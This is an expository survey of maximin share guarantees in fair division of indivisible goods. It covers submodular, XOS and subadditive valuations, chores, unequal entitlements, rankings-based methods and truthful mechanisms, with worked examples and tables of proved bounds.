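Additive valuations can't describe an agent whose goods partly replace each other, such as a basketball team that needs one center and has little use for another. If valuations are submodular or XOS, two classes that allow for this, everyone can get a fixed fraction of her maximin share (MMS) however many agents there are. For the wider class of subadditive valuations, the best proved fraction falls extremely slowly as the number of agents grows, and nobody knows whether the best possible fraction falls too.

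### Three classes of valuation

- In a submodular valuation, a good never adds more to a bundle than to a part of it. Someone with time to read two books might value one book at 1, two books at 2 and three books at 2 as well.
- A valuation is XOS, or fractionally subadditive, if it is the highest of several additive valuations. Suppose someone has room for either a bakery or a workshop. An oven and a mixer are worth 3 each in the bakery, a lathe and a saw are worth 3 each in the workshop, and she picks whichever use makes her bundle worth more. This isn't submodular, because the mixer adds nothing to the lathe alone but adds 3 to the lathe and the oven together.
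- In a subadditive valuation, merging two bundles never creates extra value. Suppose a shop pays one voucher for one or two bottles and two vouchers for three. A person who collects bottles for the vouchers has a subadditive valuation.

Every additive valuation is submodular, every submodular one is XOS, and every XOS one is subadditive. The bottles show that the last two classes differ. Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, use an equivalent definition of XOS. A valuation is XOS if the goods in every bundle can be priced so that the prices add up to the bundle's value and no part of the bundle costs more than it is worth. For three bottles, the prices would have to add up to 2 while any two bottles cost at most 1. Each bottle is in two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs would cost 4 in total, but they can cost at most 3.

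### Two agents and four goods

With additive values, two agents can always both get their full shares. This is no longer true for XOS values. Put four goods in a grid:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b |
| Bottom | c | d |

Four goods form a two-by-two grid, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. One agent values any bundle that contains a whole row at 2 and any other non-empty bundle at 1. The other agent does the same with columns. Both have an MMS of 2. If the row agent gets a whole row, the column agent gets at most the other row, which doesn't contain a whole column. So in every allocation, at least one agent gets at most 1, half of her MMS. Both valuations are XOS. The row agent's is the higher of two additive valuations. In one, a and b are worth 1 each and the other goods are worth nothing, and in the other, c and d are worth 1 each and the other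 goods are worth nothing.

If we change the 2s to 1s and the 1s to 0s, one agent values only bundles that contain a whole row, and the other values only bundles that contain a whole column. Both MMS values are then 1, but every allocation gives at least one agent a value of 0. So no positive fraction can be guaranteed for monotone valuations in general, even with two agents, which is why research concentrates on the three classes above.

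In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Ghodsi and colleagues extend the XOS example to any number of agents. They arrange 2n goods in a circle and divide them into n pairs of neighbors, each worth 2 to the first n − 1 agents. The last agent instead values at 2 the pairs formed by matching each good with its other neighbor. For every agent, a single good or any other pair is worth 1, and three or more goods are worth 2. For everyone to get a value of 2, each agent must get exactly two goods, because if anyone gets three, someone else gets at most one. But if the first n − 1 agents all get pairs worth 2 to them, the two goods left over are also one of their pairs, which is worth only 1 to the last agent.

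This group would be easy to satisfy if values were additive, because all agents but one have the same valuation. Here the last agent values every bundle in the others' partition at 1, although she could divide the same goods into n bundles worth 2 each to her. Such an example exists for every n, so the guarantee for XOS agents never rises above 1/2, and large groups don't help as they do with additive values.

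If a mismatched pair is worth 3/2 instead of 1, the valuations are submodular, and the same argument gives an upper bound of 3/4 for every n. Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis (2025) report in *Exact and approximate maximin share allocations in multi-graphs* that the exact guarantee for two agents is 2/3. For three agents, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) found an instance that rules out any guarantee above 2/3, in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations*.

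### Submodular and XOS agents

Barman and Krishnamurthy proved the first guarantee for submodular agents, 1/10 of the MMS, and later raised it to about 0.21. Ghodsi and colleagues reached 1/3 with a short argument that shows why the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of agents.

Ghodsi et al. scale each agent's values so that her MMS is 1. As with additive values, any agent who values a single good at 1/3 or more can first take it and leave, so we can assume that no such good remains. Ghodsi et al. then cap each agent's value for a bundle at 2/3 and choose the allocation with the highest total of capped values. They show that every agent gets at least 1/3 in this allocation.

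Suppose instead that Ben has less than 1/3. We compare the effects of moving a single good from another agent to him, and add them up over all the goods that he doesn't have:

- Adding a whole bundle of his MMS partition would raise his value from below 1/3 to at least 1. Because his valuation is submodular, the goods in that bundle add at least as much in total if we add each of them separately to what he has now. The separate gains therefore exceed 2/3 for each bundle and 2n/3 for all n bundles. The cap doesn't reduce them, because one good worth less than 1/3 leaves him below 2/3.
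- Suppose we take each good in turn from another agent and return it before taking the next. Submodularity implies that her losses add up to at most the capped value of her bundle, which is at most 2/3. The losses of all n − 1 other agents add up to at most 2(n − 1)/3.

The gains exceed the losses, so at least one of these moves raises the total. But we chose the allocation with the highest total, so Ben must have at least 1/3. Each additional agent adds 2/3 to both sums, so the argument works for any number of agents.

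For XOS agents, a single good may add nothing to a bundle, so Ghodsi and colleagues move larger pieces and guarantee only 1/5. If every good is worth less than 1/5, Ben can cut each of the n bundles in his MMS partition into two pieces worth at least 2/5 each, by adding goods until their prices reach 2/5. With values capped at 2/5, any of these 2n pieces would raise his value from below 1/5 to 2/5, so his gains over all the pieces add up to more than 2n/5. The prices also ensure that each other agent's losses, added up over all the pieces, are at most 2/5, the cap on her bundle's value. The other agents' losses therefore add up to at most 2(n − 1)/5, which is less than Ben's gains, so again at least one of the moves raises the total value.

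Later work raised the XOS guarantee to 3/13 and then to 4/17, or about 0.235. Feige and Grinberg also proved a guarantee of slightly more than 11/40 for large enough groups. In November 2026, Li and Sun proved a guarantee of 5/16, or 0.3125, for every n. They set aside some goods to give out whole and divide the others fractionally, using additive values based on the prices. Then they round the fractions, and each agent loses at most one good in the rounding.

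*On fair allocation of indivisible goods to submodular agents* (Ben Uziahu and Feige, 2023) uses a bidding game in which each agent starts with a budget of 1/n. In every round, the highest bidder picks a good and pays her bid. Scale one agent's MMS to 1, and suppose he always bids 3/(2n) times the value that the best remaining good would add to his bundle. Half his budget then buys him goods worth 1/3. Until he has spent that much, the others pay at least 3/(2n) for each unit of value that the goods they take would have added to his bundle. Their budgets add up to less than 1, so they take less than 2n/3 of this value from the n bundles of his MMS partition. At least one bundle therefore loses less than 2/3, and its remaining goods, together with those he already has, are worth more than 1/3 to him.

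A more careful version of this strategy guarantees n/(3n − 2) of the MMS, which is 1/2 for two agents and 3/7 for three and falls toward 1/3. With a modified game, Ben Uziahu and Feige guarantee 10/27, or about 0.370, plus a term proportional to 1/n, so this guarantee also falls with n but stays above 10/27. No bidding strategy in the game guarantees XOS agents a constant fraction of their MMS.

### Subadditive agents: from log m to log* n

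The argument for XOS agents relies on prices for single goods, and without them it no longer limits how much the other agents lose. The first guarantee for subadditive agents came from approximating their valuations by XOS ones, which weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with the number of goods m. Ghodsi and colleagues obtained 1/(10⌈log m⌉), with log base 2, so the guarantee is 1/100 for a thousand goods. This bound falls as the number of goods grows, even if the number of agents stays the same.

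For subadditive valuations, Seddighin and Seddighin (2024) proved a guarantee that depends on the number of agents n instead of the number of items m. Their guarantee is 1/(c log n log log n), where c is a constant above 1,000. Feige and Huang (2025) improved this to 1/(14 log n) in *Concentration and maximin fair allocations for subadditive valuations*.

Much larger gains came from letting bundles overlap at first and removing the overlaps afterwards. Seddighin and Seddighin (2025), in *Beating the Logarithmic Barrier for the Subadditive Maximin Share Problem*, showed that every agent can get a bundle worth half her MMS if each good may be in a number of bundles proportional to log log n. Feige (2025), in *From multi-allocations to allocations, with subadditive valuations*, proved that removing the overlaps reduces the guarantee by little more than a factor equal to the number of bundles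 that share a good. Together, these results guarantee each agent a constant times 1/log log n of her MMS. This was still the best bound in October 2026, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026).

A month later, Li and Sun replaced log log n with the iterated logarithm, log* n, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. Taking base-2 logarithms of 65,536 repeatedly gives 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* 65,536 is 4. The value is 5 for every larger n up to 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

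Let D be the smallest power of two that is at least 1 + log* n. Li and Sun guarantee every agent

$$\frac{1}{4D-2}\;>\;\frac{1}{8(1+\log^* n)}$$

of her MMS. For three group sizes this gives:

| Agents | log* n | D | Li and Sun | Feige and Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/14 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 1/14 | 1/56 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 8 | 1/30 | 1/224 |

The fraction stays at 1/30 until log* n exceeds 7, which would require far more agents than could exist. For five to thirteen agents, the 1/n guarantee that follows from the residual maximin share is higher than 1/14.

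### Serving agents in layers

Li and Sun first let agents leave with single goods that meet their target. They then give out bundles in layers. In each layer, some of the waiting agents get disjoint bundles, and each values her bundle at half her MMS or more. These agents take no part in later layers, but all the goods become available again to the agents still waiting. Every waiting agent can therefore still choose from all n bundles of her MMS partition, while fewer and fewer agents compete with her.

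Each good is in at most one bundle per layer, so the number of layers limits how many bundles can contain the same good. The proof has to show that few layers are enough.

If u agents are waiting and k is n/u rounded down, a lemma of Seddighin and Seddighin gives a layer that serves all but a fraction 1/(k + 1) of them. After the first three layers, the number waiting is at most n/2, n/6 and n/42. Each layer roughly squares the ratio n/u, so about log log n layers are needed. From the fourth layer on, Li and Sun use bids to make the ratio grow exponentially at each layer instead of squaring it.

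Each waiting agent divides a total budget of 1 among her bids, and every good goes to its highest bidder. The bids only decide who gets what, so no one pays anything. The argument starts with a single bundle worth 1 to Ben. If the competing bids on the bundle add up to at most half of what he bids on it in total, he has a random way of bidding that wins him goods worth at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

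The reason comes from a game between two bidders who both have Ben's valuation and the same budget, where a tie counts as a win for both. Every good goes to at least one of them, so by subadditivity at least one bidder succeeds, meaning that they win goods worth at least 1/2. By symmetry, Ben has a bid that succeeds at least half the time against any randomized strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, he then has a single randomized strategy that succeeds at least half the time against every opposing bid. Ben uses half of his money for this strategy and the other half to raise every bid slightly, so that he also wins the ties.

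An agent who is still waiting splits her budget into ℓ equal parts and spends each on a bundle drawn at random from her MMS partition. The other u − 1 waiting agents have at most u − 1 to bid in total, spread over her n separate bundles. If ℓ is at most n/(4(u − 1)), their bids on at least half of her bundles are low enough for the fact above to apply. Each attempt then succeeds with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and all of them fail with probability at most (3/4)^ℓ. When fewer agents are waiting, each can make more attempts, and her chance of failing drops exponentially with the number of attempts.

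With 65,536 agents, the numbers develop as follows:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents still waiting, at most | 32,768 | 10,922 | 1,560 | 87 | 0 |

In the fourth layer, each of the 1,560 agents can make 10 attempts, and on average at most 1,560 × (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 87.8 agents fail, so some outcome leaves at most 87 waiting. In the fifth layer, each agent can make 190 attempts, and the expected number of failures is far below 1, so some outcome serves everyone. In general, 1 + log* n layers are enough.

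Now each good is in at most five bundles. Feige's theorem needs a power of two, so D is 8. The theorem reduces the overlapping bundles to parts that don't overlap, each worth at least

$$\frac{v(B)}{D}-\frac{D-1}{D}\,\delta$$

to its owner, where B is her overlapping bundle and δ is the value of its best single good. Every B is worth at least 1/2, and every single good is worth less than the target, because anyone who valued one more highly has already left with it. With a target of 1/30, the formula gives at least 1/16 − 7/8 × 1/30 = 1/30.

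For groups of realistic size, the faster layers make no difference to the guarantee. Repeating the step of Seddighin and Seddighin leaves at most n/1,806 agents after the fourth layer, so a group of fewer than 1,806 agents needs only four layers. This guarantees each agent 1/14 of their maximin share, which is more than the formula above gives for groups of 17 or more. With the same step, any group smaller than 10⁵² needs at most eight layers, which gives 1/30. The log* n result matters because it brings the general bound closer to a constant.

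### Could one fraction work for every n?

No known example shows that the best achievable fraction for subadditive agents falls as n grows. The circle of goods gives the best known upper bound, which is 1/2 for every n, and Christodoulou and colleagues proved that this fraction is always achievable for up to four agents. With two agents, cut and choose is enough, because subadditivity makes the better of two bundles worth at least half as much as all the goods together.

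With three agents, take Ann's MMS partition into three bundles. Ben and Carol each merge two of their bundles, so that each has a partition into two bundles worth at least 1 to its owner. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Ben's partition cuts each of Ann's bundles into two parts, at least one of them worth 1/2 or more to her. For at least two of her three bundles, such a part lies on the same side of Ben's cut.
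2. Ben takes goods only from the other side. Carol's partition cuts that side into two parts, and Ben takes one that is worth at least 1/2 to him.
3. One of Carol's two bundles is still complete, so the remaining goods are worth at least 1 to her. Ann's two valuable parts are also untouched. Ann divides the remaining goods in two, with one of these parts on each side, and Carol chooses.

Ann's half is worth at least 1/2 to her, and Carol's is worth at least half of what remained.

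Together with the results for larger groups, the proved fractions and upper bounds are:

| Agents | Submodular | XOS | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 or more | 10/27 to 3/4 | 5/16 to 1/2 | proved fraction falls with n; at most 1/2 |

Some larger groups of subadditive agents can also reach 1/2. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this guarantee for any number of agents who have only two different valuations between them. Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis prove it for any number of agents when each good matters to at most two of them, such as pieces of land that each border two farms. In that setting, XOS agents can get 2/3 and additive agents their full shares.

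Li and Sun also looked for the least extra structure that gives a constant guarantee. They use a family of classes between subadditive and XOS, in which prices need to exist only when a bundle is sorted into at most q groups and each group is priced as a whole. The class is subadditive when q = 2 and XOS when q is the number of goods. The three bottles have such prices for any two groups, but not for three. Everyone can get 1/6 of her MMS if q is at least n, and 1/4 if q is at least 2n. Prices for 2n groups are enough to limit what an agent loses to 2n disjoint pieces, as in the proof for XOS agents. The guarantee is also constant if q is a fixed fraction of n, for example 1/17 for q = n/2.

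The question is open when q grows more slowly than n, including when q = 2. In these cases, nobody has proved that a fixed fraction can be guaranteed for every number of agents, and nobody has found an example, with any number of agents, in which they can't all get half of their maximin shares.

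## What changes for chores, unequal entitlements and rankings?

The bounds so far assume that the items are goods, that all agents have equal claims, and that whoever divides the goods knows everyone's values. Results for chores closely match those for goods. When claims are unequal, or when only the agents' rankings of the items are known, some guarantees fall toward zero as the number of agents grows, even with additive values.

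### Chores

A chore is an item that agents would rather avoid, such as a cleaning shift. Someone has to do every chore, and each agent i has an additive cost function c_i. Her maximin share (MMS) is now a cost. She divides the chores into n bundles, expects to get the costliest one, and picks the division that makes this bundle as cheap as possible:

$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \min_{(B_1,\dots,B_n)} \; \max_{1\le j\le n} c_i(B_j).$$

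For chores, a guarantee is a number β of at least 1 such that no agent's disutility from her bundle exceeds β times her MMS. With two agents, cut and choose still achieves β = 1.

An agent's MMS for chores is at least her proportional share, because the costliest bundle costs at least the average. It is also at least the cost of any single chore, because some bundle has to contain that chore. These two facts are enough for a simple guarantee. Suppose the agents take turns, each picking the remaining chore that costs her least. Leave out the last chore Ben picks, and call its cost to him L. He picked each of his other chores before every other agent made her next pick, so his bundle without the last chore costs him no more than anyone else's bundle. Adding this up over all n bundles gives

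$$c(\text{Ben's bundle}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{total cost}}{n}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)L \;\le\; \Big(2-\frac1n\Big)\mathrm{MMS}.$$

Lin and colleagues credit Aziz, Rauchecker, Schryen and Walsh with the first guarantee for chores, a factor of 2 − 1/n. Later work lowered the factor to 4/3 and then 11/9. In 2023, Huang and Segal-Halevi reached 13/11 for every n, using a connection to job scheduling.

One of the main tools in proofs for goods does not work for chores. An agent who leaves with a single good never lowers the MMS of the others, but an agent who leaves with a single chore can raise theirs. If two agents have chores that cost 4, 3 and 1, the MMS is 4. If one of them does the chore that costs 3 and leaves, the other has to do the remaining two, which cost 5 in total.

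The known bounds are still much like those for goods:

| | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every n | 7/9 | 13/11 |
| Limit from three agents | 39/40 | 44/43 |
| Limit from four agents | 20/21 | 31/30 |
| Distance from 1 for large n, at least | order 1/(log n)² | order 1/(log n)² |
| Distance from 1 for large n, at most | order (log log n / log n)^(1/8) | order (log log n / log n)^(1/24) |

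The limits for three and four agents come from instances with nine and eleven chores. Ezra and Garbuz adapted their code construction to get the lower bound for large n, and Lin and colleagues proved the upper bound, so the best factor for chores also tends to 1. The proved convergence is even slower than for goods. To halve the upper bound's distance from 1, log n has to grow by a factor of at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

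With few enough chores, there is always an allocation in which no one does more than her maximin share. For large groups of n agents, the limit is n + Θ(log n) items, as it is for goods, although the known bounds require larger groups for chores. Hummel's condition for n + 6 items is met with at least 60 agents for goods and at least 167 for chores.

### Claims of different sizes

Heirs may have unequal rights to an estate, and business partners may have invested different amounts. Suppose agent i has an entitlement e_i, and the entitlements add up to 1. The ordinary MMS makes little sense here. If two agents are entitled to 9/10 and 1/10 of ten identical goods, the first should get more than the five goods that an even split gives her.

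Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents*, proposed the weighted maximin share. The agent imagines dividing the goods among all the agents by her own values, and tries to give everyone as much value per unit of entitlement as possible:

$$\mathrm{WMMS}_i=\max_{(B_1,\dots,B_n)}\;\min_{j}\; v_i(B_j)\,\frac{e_i}{e_j}.$$

In their example, an agent with an entitlement of 1/3 shares five goods with an agent whose entitlement is 2/3. She values the goods at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 9. She can split them into 4 + 4 = 8 for herself and 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 for the other agent, so her weighted share is 8. Treating the other agent as two agents with entitlements of 1/3 each would lower her share to 7, because in any split into three bundles, the worst is worth at most 7. With equal entitlements, the weighted share is the same as the MMS.

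Farhadi and colleagues proved that the best fraction of the weighted share that everyone can be sure to get is exactly 1/n. A version of their bad instance with three agents looks like this:

| | Claim | a | b | c | d | e | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, each | 1% | 3 | 3 | 294 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Carol | 98% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 3 | 3 | 294 |

Ann and Ben each think that a fair division gives them a and b and leaves c to Carol. Carol thinks that it gives them d and e and leaves her a, b and c. For Ann and Ben both to get anything they value, they must take two of the goods a, b and c. Carol is then left with at most 98 + 3 + 3 = 104, about 35% of her share. In the version with n agents, n − 1 of them have tiny claims and take all but one of the n goods that Carol values most. As their claims shrink, the fraction of her share left for Carol approaches 1/n.

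Agents can always get the same fraction by taking turns picking their favorite remaining good, in order from largest claim to smallest. In her own weighted division, the agent who picks third would set aside a bundle for each of the first three agents, including herself. Their claims are at least as large as hers, so each of these bundles is worth at least her weighted share to her. Only two goods are gone when her first turn comes, so at least one of the three bundles is still complete. From then on, she has the first pick out of every n, so she gets at least 1/n of that bundle's value. The same argument works for any place in the order. *On the Fair Allocation to Asymmetric Agents with Binary XOS Valuations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this guarantee to XOS valuations.

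The instance depends on good c, which is worth 98 times Ann's weighted share to her. With equal claims, we could lower such a value to one share without changing her MMS. Here, lowering c to 3 would reduce her weighted share from 3 to 3/98, because she uses c to satisfy Carol's claim. Farhadi and colleagues show that if no good is worth more to any agent than her weighted share, every agent can get half of her weighted share for any n. They also drew values from eBay bids for groups of 10, 50 and 200 agents, with 1,000 random sets of entitlements per setting. In these experiments, everyone could get a full weighted share unless there were barely more goods than agents.

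### The AnyPrice share

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, object that an agent's weighted share depends on how the rest of the entitlement is divided among the other agents. An agent entitled to 99% of 100 identical goods has a weighted share of 0 if there are 101 agents, because one of them must get nothing. They propose using the AnyPrice share instead, which came up earlier for equal entitlements. An agent's budget is now her entitlement b instead of 1/n, and the prices still add up to 1.

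Equivalently, an agent's AnyPrice share is at least z if she can spread a total weight of 1 over bundles worth at least z to her, so that the bundles containing any one good have a total weight of at most b. Babaioff and colleagues give the example of an agent with a claim of b = 2/5 who values five goods at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. She can put weight 2/5 on the good worth 2 and weight 1/5 on each of the three pairs of goods worth 1, so her share is at least 2. If every good costs a fifth of its value, her budget of 2/5 buys at most 2, so her share is exactly 2.

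Every agent can get at least 3/5 of her AnyPrice share, regardless of the number of agents and their entitlements. An agent whose entitlement b is more than 1/3 can get a larger fraction, 1/(2 − b). The proof uses a bidding game like the one for submodular agents, with entitlements as budgets.

A simpler strategy, which guarantees Ben half his share, shows why the guaranteed fraction does not depend on n. Scale Ben's values so that his share is 1, and cap the value of each good at 1. The weights then imply that the goods are together worth at least 1/b to him. He always bids b times the value of the best remaining good.

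- The other agents have 1 − b to spend between them, however many they are. They pay at least b per unit of value to Ben, so they take goods worth at most 1/b − 1 to him. That leaves at least 1 for him.
- Ben may run out of money first. His budget buys goods worth 1 at his own bids, so this happens only if the next good is worth more than what he still lacks. The next good is worth no more than any good he already has, so he already has more than 1/2.

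The instance with Ann, Ben and Carol is easy by this standard. If a, b and c cost 1/3 each, Ann and Ben can't afford any of them with 1% of the money, so their AnyPrice shares are 0 and Carol can have everything. But the AnyPrice share can also be very small for an agent with a large claim. Suppose an agent with a 98% claim values three goods at 1, 1 and 98, and two other agents have claims of 1% each. Her weighted share is 98. If the good she values at 98 costs all the money and the others are free, she can afford only the two small ones, so her AnyPrice share is 2. Chen and colleagues use such instances to show that the AnyPrice share can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the weighted share. A guarantee of 3/5 of the AnyPrice share therefore doesn't improve on the 1/n guarantee.

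Unequal entitlements also weaken the argument that lets an agent leave with one good. *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations*, a 2026 paper on lotteries, points out that if someone with a very low entitlement wins a valuable item, the AnyPrice shares of the others can fall to 0. For example, suppose three agents with entitlements of 50%, 48% and 2% divide two equally good houses. The first agent can always afford one of the houses, so her AnyPrice share is a house. If the agent with the 2% entitlement wins one, the remaining house can cost everyone's combined budget. The first agent then can't afford it, so her share falls to 0.

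### Many agents or small claims?

With equal entitlements, a larger group always means smaller claims, since each is 1/n. Unequal entitlements make it possible to separate the two. In their paper on almost all agents, Ezra and Garbuz proved that everyone can get her full AnyPrice share if the claims add up to at most 1 − ε and none of them is larger than

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2048\,\ln(8/\varepsilon)},$$

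for any ε up to 1/2. If a tenth of the total is unclaimed, each claim can be at most about one part in 900,000. The condition doesn't mention the number of agents.

Large numbers alone are not enough, as another instance from the same paper makes clear. Five agents all value thirteen goods at 137, 135, 119, 79, 77, 76, 54, 50, 49, 10, 9, 8 and 6. Each has a claim of 10/51, which leaves 1/51 unclaimed. Ezra and Garbuz find weights showing that each agent's AnyPrice share is at least 153. The goods are worth 809, so five bundles worth 153 could waste at most 44 between them. They always waste more:

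- No bundle can contain two of the three best goods, because it would waste at least 135 + 119 − 153 = 101.
- The bundle with the 119 needs 34 more. The four smallest goods add up to only 33, so it must include a good worth 49 or more, and it wastes at least 15.
- The bundles with the 137 and the 135 need 16 and 18 more, which is again 34 in total. At least one of them must also include a good worth 49 or more, and it wastes at least 31.

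The total waste is at least 46, so the five agents can't all get 153. This doesn't change if we add a thousand agents, or a million, whose claims add up to 1/102. None of the new agents can afford a good if all thirteen cost the same, so their AnyPrice shares are 0. The original five keep the same shares and still can't all get them, even though 1/102 of the total remains unclaimed. Full shares can therefore fail in a group of any size if a few claims are large. By adding goods worth 153, Ezra and Garbuz also show that the largest safe claim is at most 13ε for small ε.

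Small claims help when the proof rounds fractions of bundles. As in the proofs for equal claims, almost every agent gets one whole bundle, and a few remain undecided. At most 2 + (16/ε) ln(1/z) undecided agents have a claim of z or more, so there can be many undecided agents only if their claims are tiny. Under the cap, their claims add up to at most ε/16.

To serve the undecided agents, the procedure reserves one good in every 8/ε along the common ranking. An agent with claim b values all the goods at 1/b shares or more, so the reserved goods are worth at least ε/(8b) shares to her. She is entitled to a fraction 16b/ε of them, which is worth at least two shares, and she loses at most one share when fractions are rounded to whole goods. The undecided agents' fractions add up to at most 1, so the reserve is large enough.

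If the claims add up to the whole and are all small enough, the organizers can reduce each claim by a small fraction ε and give everyone her AnyPrice share for the reduced claim.

### When agents only rank the goods

Organizers may know only how each agent ranks the individual goods. In that case, no method can guarantee more than 1/H_n of the MMS, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016, *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*). H_n grows like the natural logarithm of n. The limit holds whether or not the method gives agents a reason to report their rankings honestly.

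To see where H_n comes from, suppose that two agents rank many goods in the same order and the organizers know only these rankings. One agent doesn't get the top good. That good may be worth as much to her as all the others together, in which case her MMS is the value of all the others. To be sure of a fraction α of it, she needs about a fraction α of the goods. The other agent may value all goods equally, so he needs about α/2 of the goods. Together they need about 3α/2 of the goods, so α is at most about 2/3.

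If n agents are ordered by the rank of the best good each receives, the j-th agent gets none of the top j − 1 goods. She may value each of those at a full share and the other goods equally, with the others together worth n − j + 1 shares. To get a fraction α of her share, she then needs a fraction α/(n − j + 1) of the other goods. Over all agents, these fractions add up to α · H_n, which can be at most about 1, so α is at most about 1/H_n.

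The same count suggests how to share the goods: the j-th agent should get a fraction of the later goods in proportion to 1/(n − j + 1). Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, proved that 1/(2H_n) is always possible, so the best fraction is of order 1/log n:

| Agents | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable, 1/(2H_n) | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.171 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
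| Impossible to exceed, 1/H_n | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.341 | 0.134 | 0.069 |

For chores, rankings are enough to guarantee a constant factor. The turn-taking method above uses only rankings, and its factor is always below 2. Lin and colleagues report that Aziz, Li and Wu improved this to 5/3. *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences* (2020) proves that no deterministic method based on rankings can do better than 4/3 for two agents or 7/5 for three. Rankings are more useful for chores than for goods because no single chore is a bigger burden than the MMS, so one badly placed chore does limited harm. A single good can be worth far more than the MMS, and you can't tell from a ranking whether it is.

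### Comparing whole bundles

A question about bundles can reveal this. If an agent says whether she prefers the top good or all the others together, the organizers know which of the two cases above they are closer to. Lin and colleagues show that questions of this kind are enough for almost full shares. For any fixed ε and a large enough group, their method gives everyone at least 1 − ε of her MMS for goods, or at most 1 + ε times her MMS for chores, and asks only which of two bundles an agent prefers. With m items it needs on the order of

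$$\frac{n^2\log m}{\varepsilon}+\frac{n^8}{\varepsilon^6}$$

comparisons.

For a fixed group, the number of questions grows only with log m, so with very many goods the method needs far fewer questions than ranking them all would. The advantage comes from the kind of question, since even a complete ranking of single goods can't guarantee more than 1/H_n. But the second term makes the method impractical, because with 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1 it is 10³⁰ before any constant factor.

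### When agents can lie

All the guarantees that use numerical values assume that agents report those values honestly. Even under cut and choose, an agent can gain by lying. In the earlier example, Ann values a, b, c and d at 7, 2, 6 and 10, and an honest cut leaves her with a and c, worth 13. If she knows Ben's values, she can offer {a, d} and {b, c} instead. Ben prefers {b, c}, so Ann gets {a, d}, worth 17.

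A method is truthful in expectation if an agent can never raise the average value she receives by misreporting, whatever the others report. The method may use a lottery, but no payments. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, proved how much of the MMS such methods can guarantee in every outcome of the lottery:

- exactly 2/3 for two agents;
- at most 6/7 for three agents;
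- at most 9/10 for any larger group.

So the loss is at least 1/10 for any number of agents, whereas without the truthfulness requirement it tends to 0 as that number grows. The 9/10 bound holds even with only n + 5 goods, when everyone could get her full share if the organizers knew the true values.

Early guarantees for truthful lotteries also fell with n. The first was 1/n, and a later one of order 1/log n used only rankings. Ma, Tao and Wang then proved a guarantee of 1/6 for every n, so the best fraction for four or more agents lies between 1/6 and 9/10. Truthful methods without lotteries face a stricter limit. Amanatidis and colleagues showed that no deterministic truthful method can guarantee two agents more than half their MMS when there are four or more goods.

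Babaioff and Frosh also calculate how much a method must let agents gain by lying if it promises them more than 9/10 of their shares. A method that promises full shares to n agents must allow a relative gain of at least about 1/(10n), or one part in 10,000 for 1,000 agents. This minimum shrinks as the number of agents grows, but nobody has shown that allowing so small a gain is enough to promise full shares.
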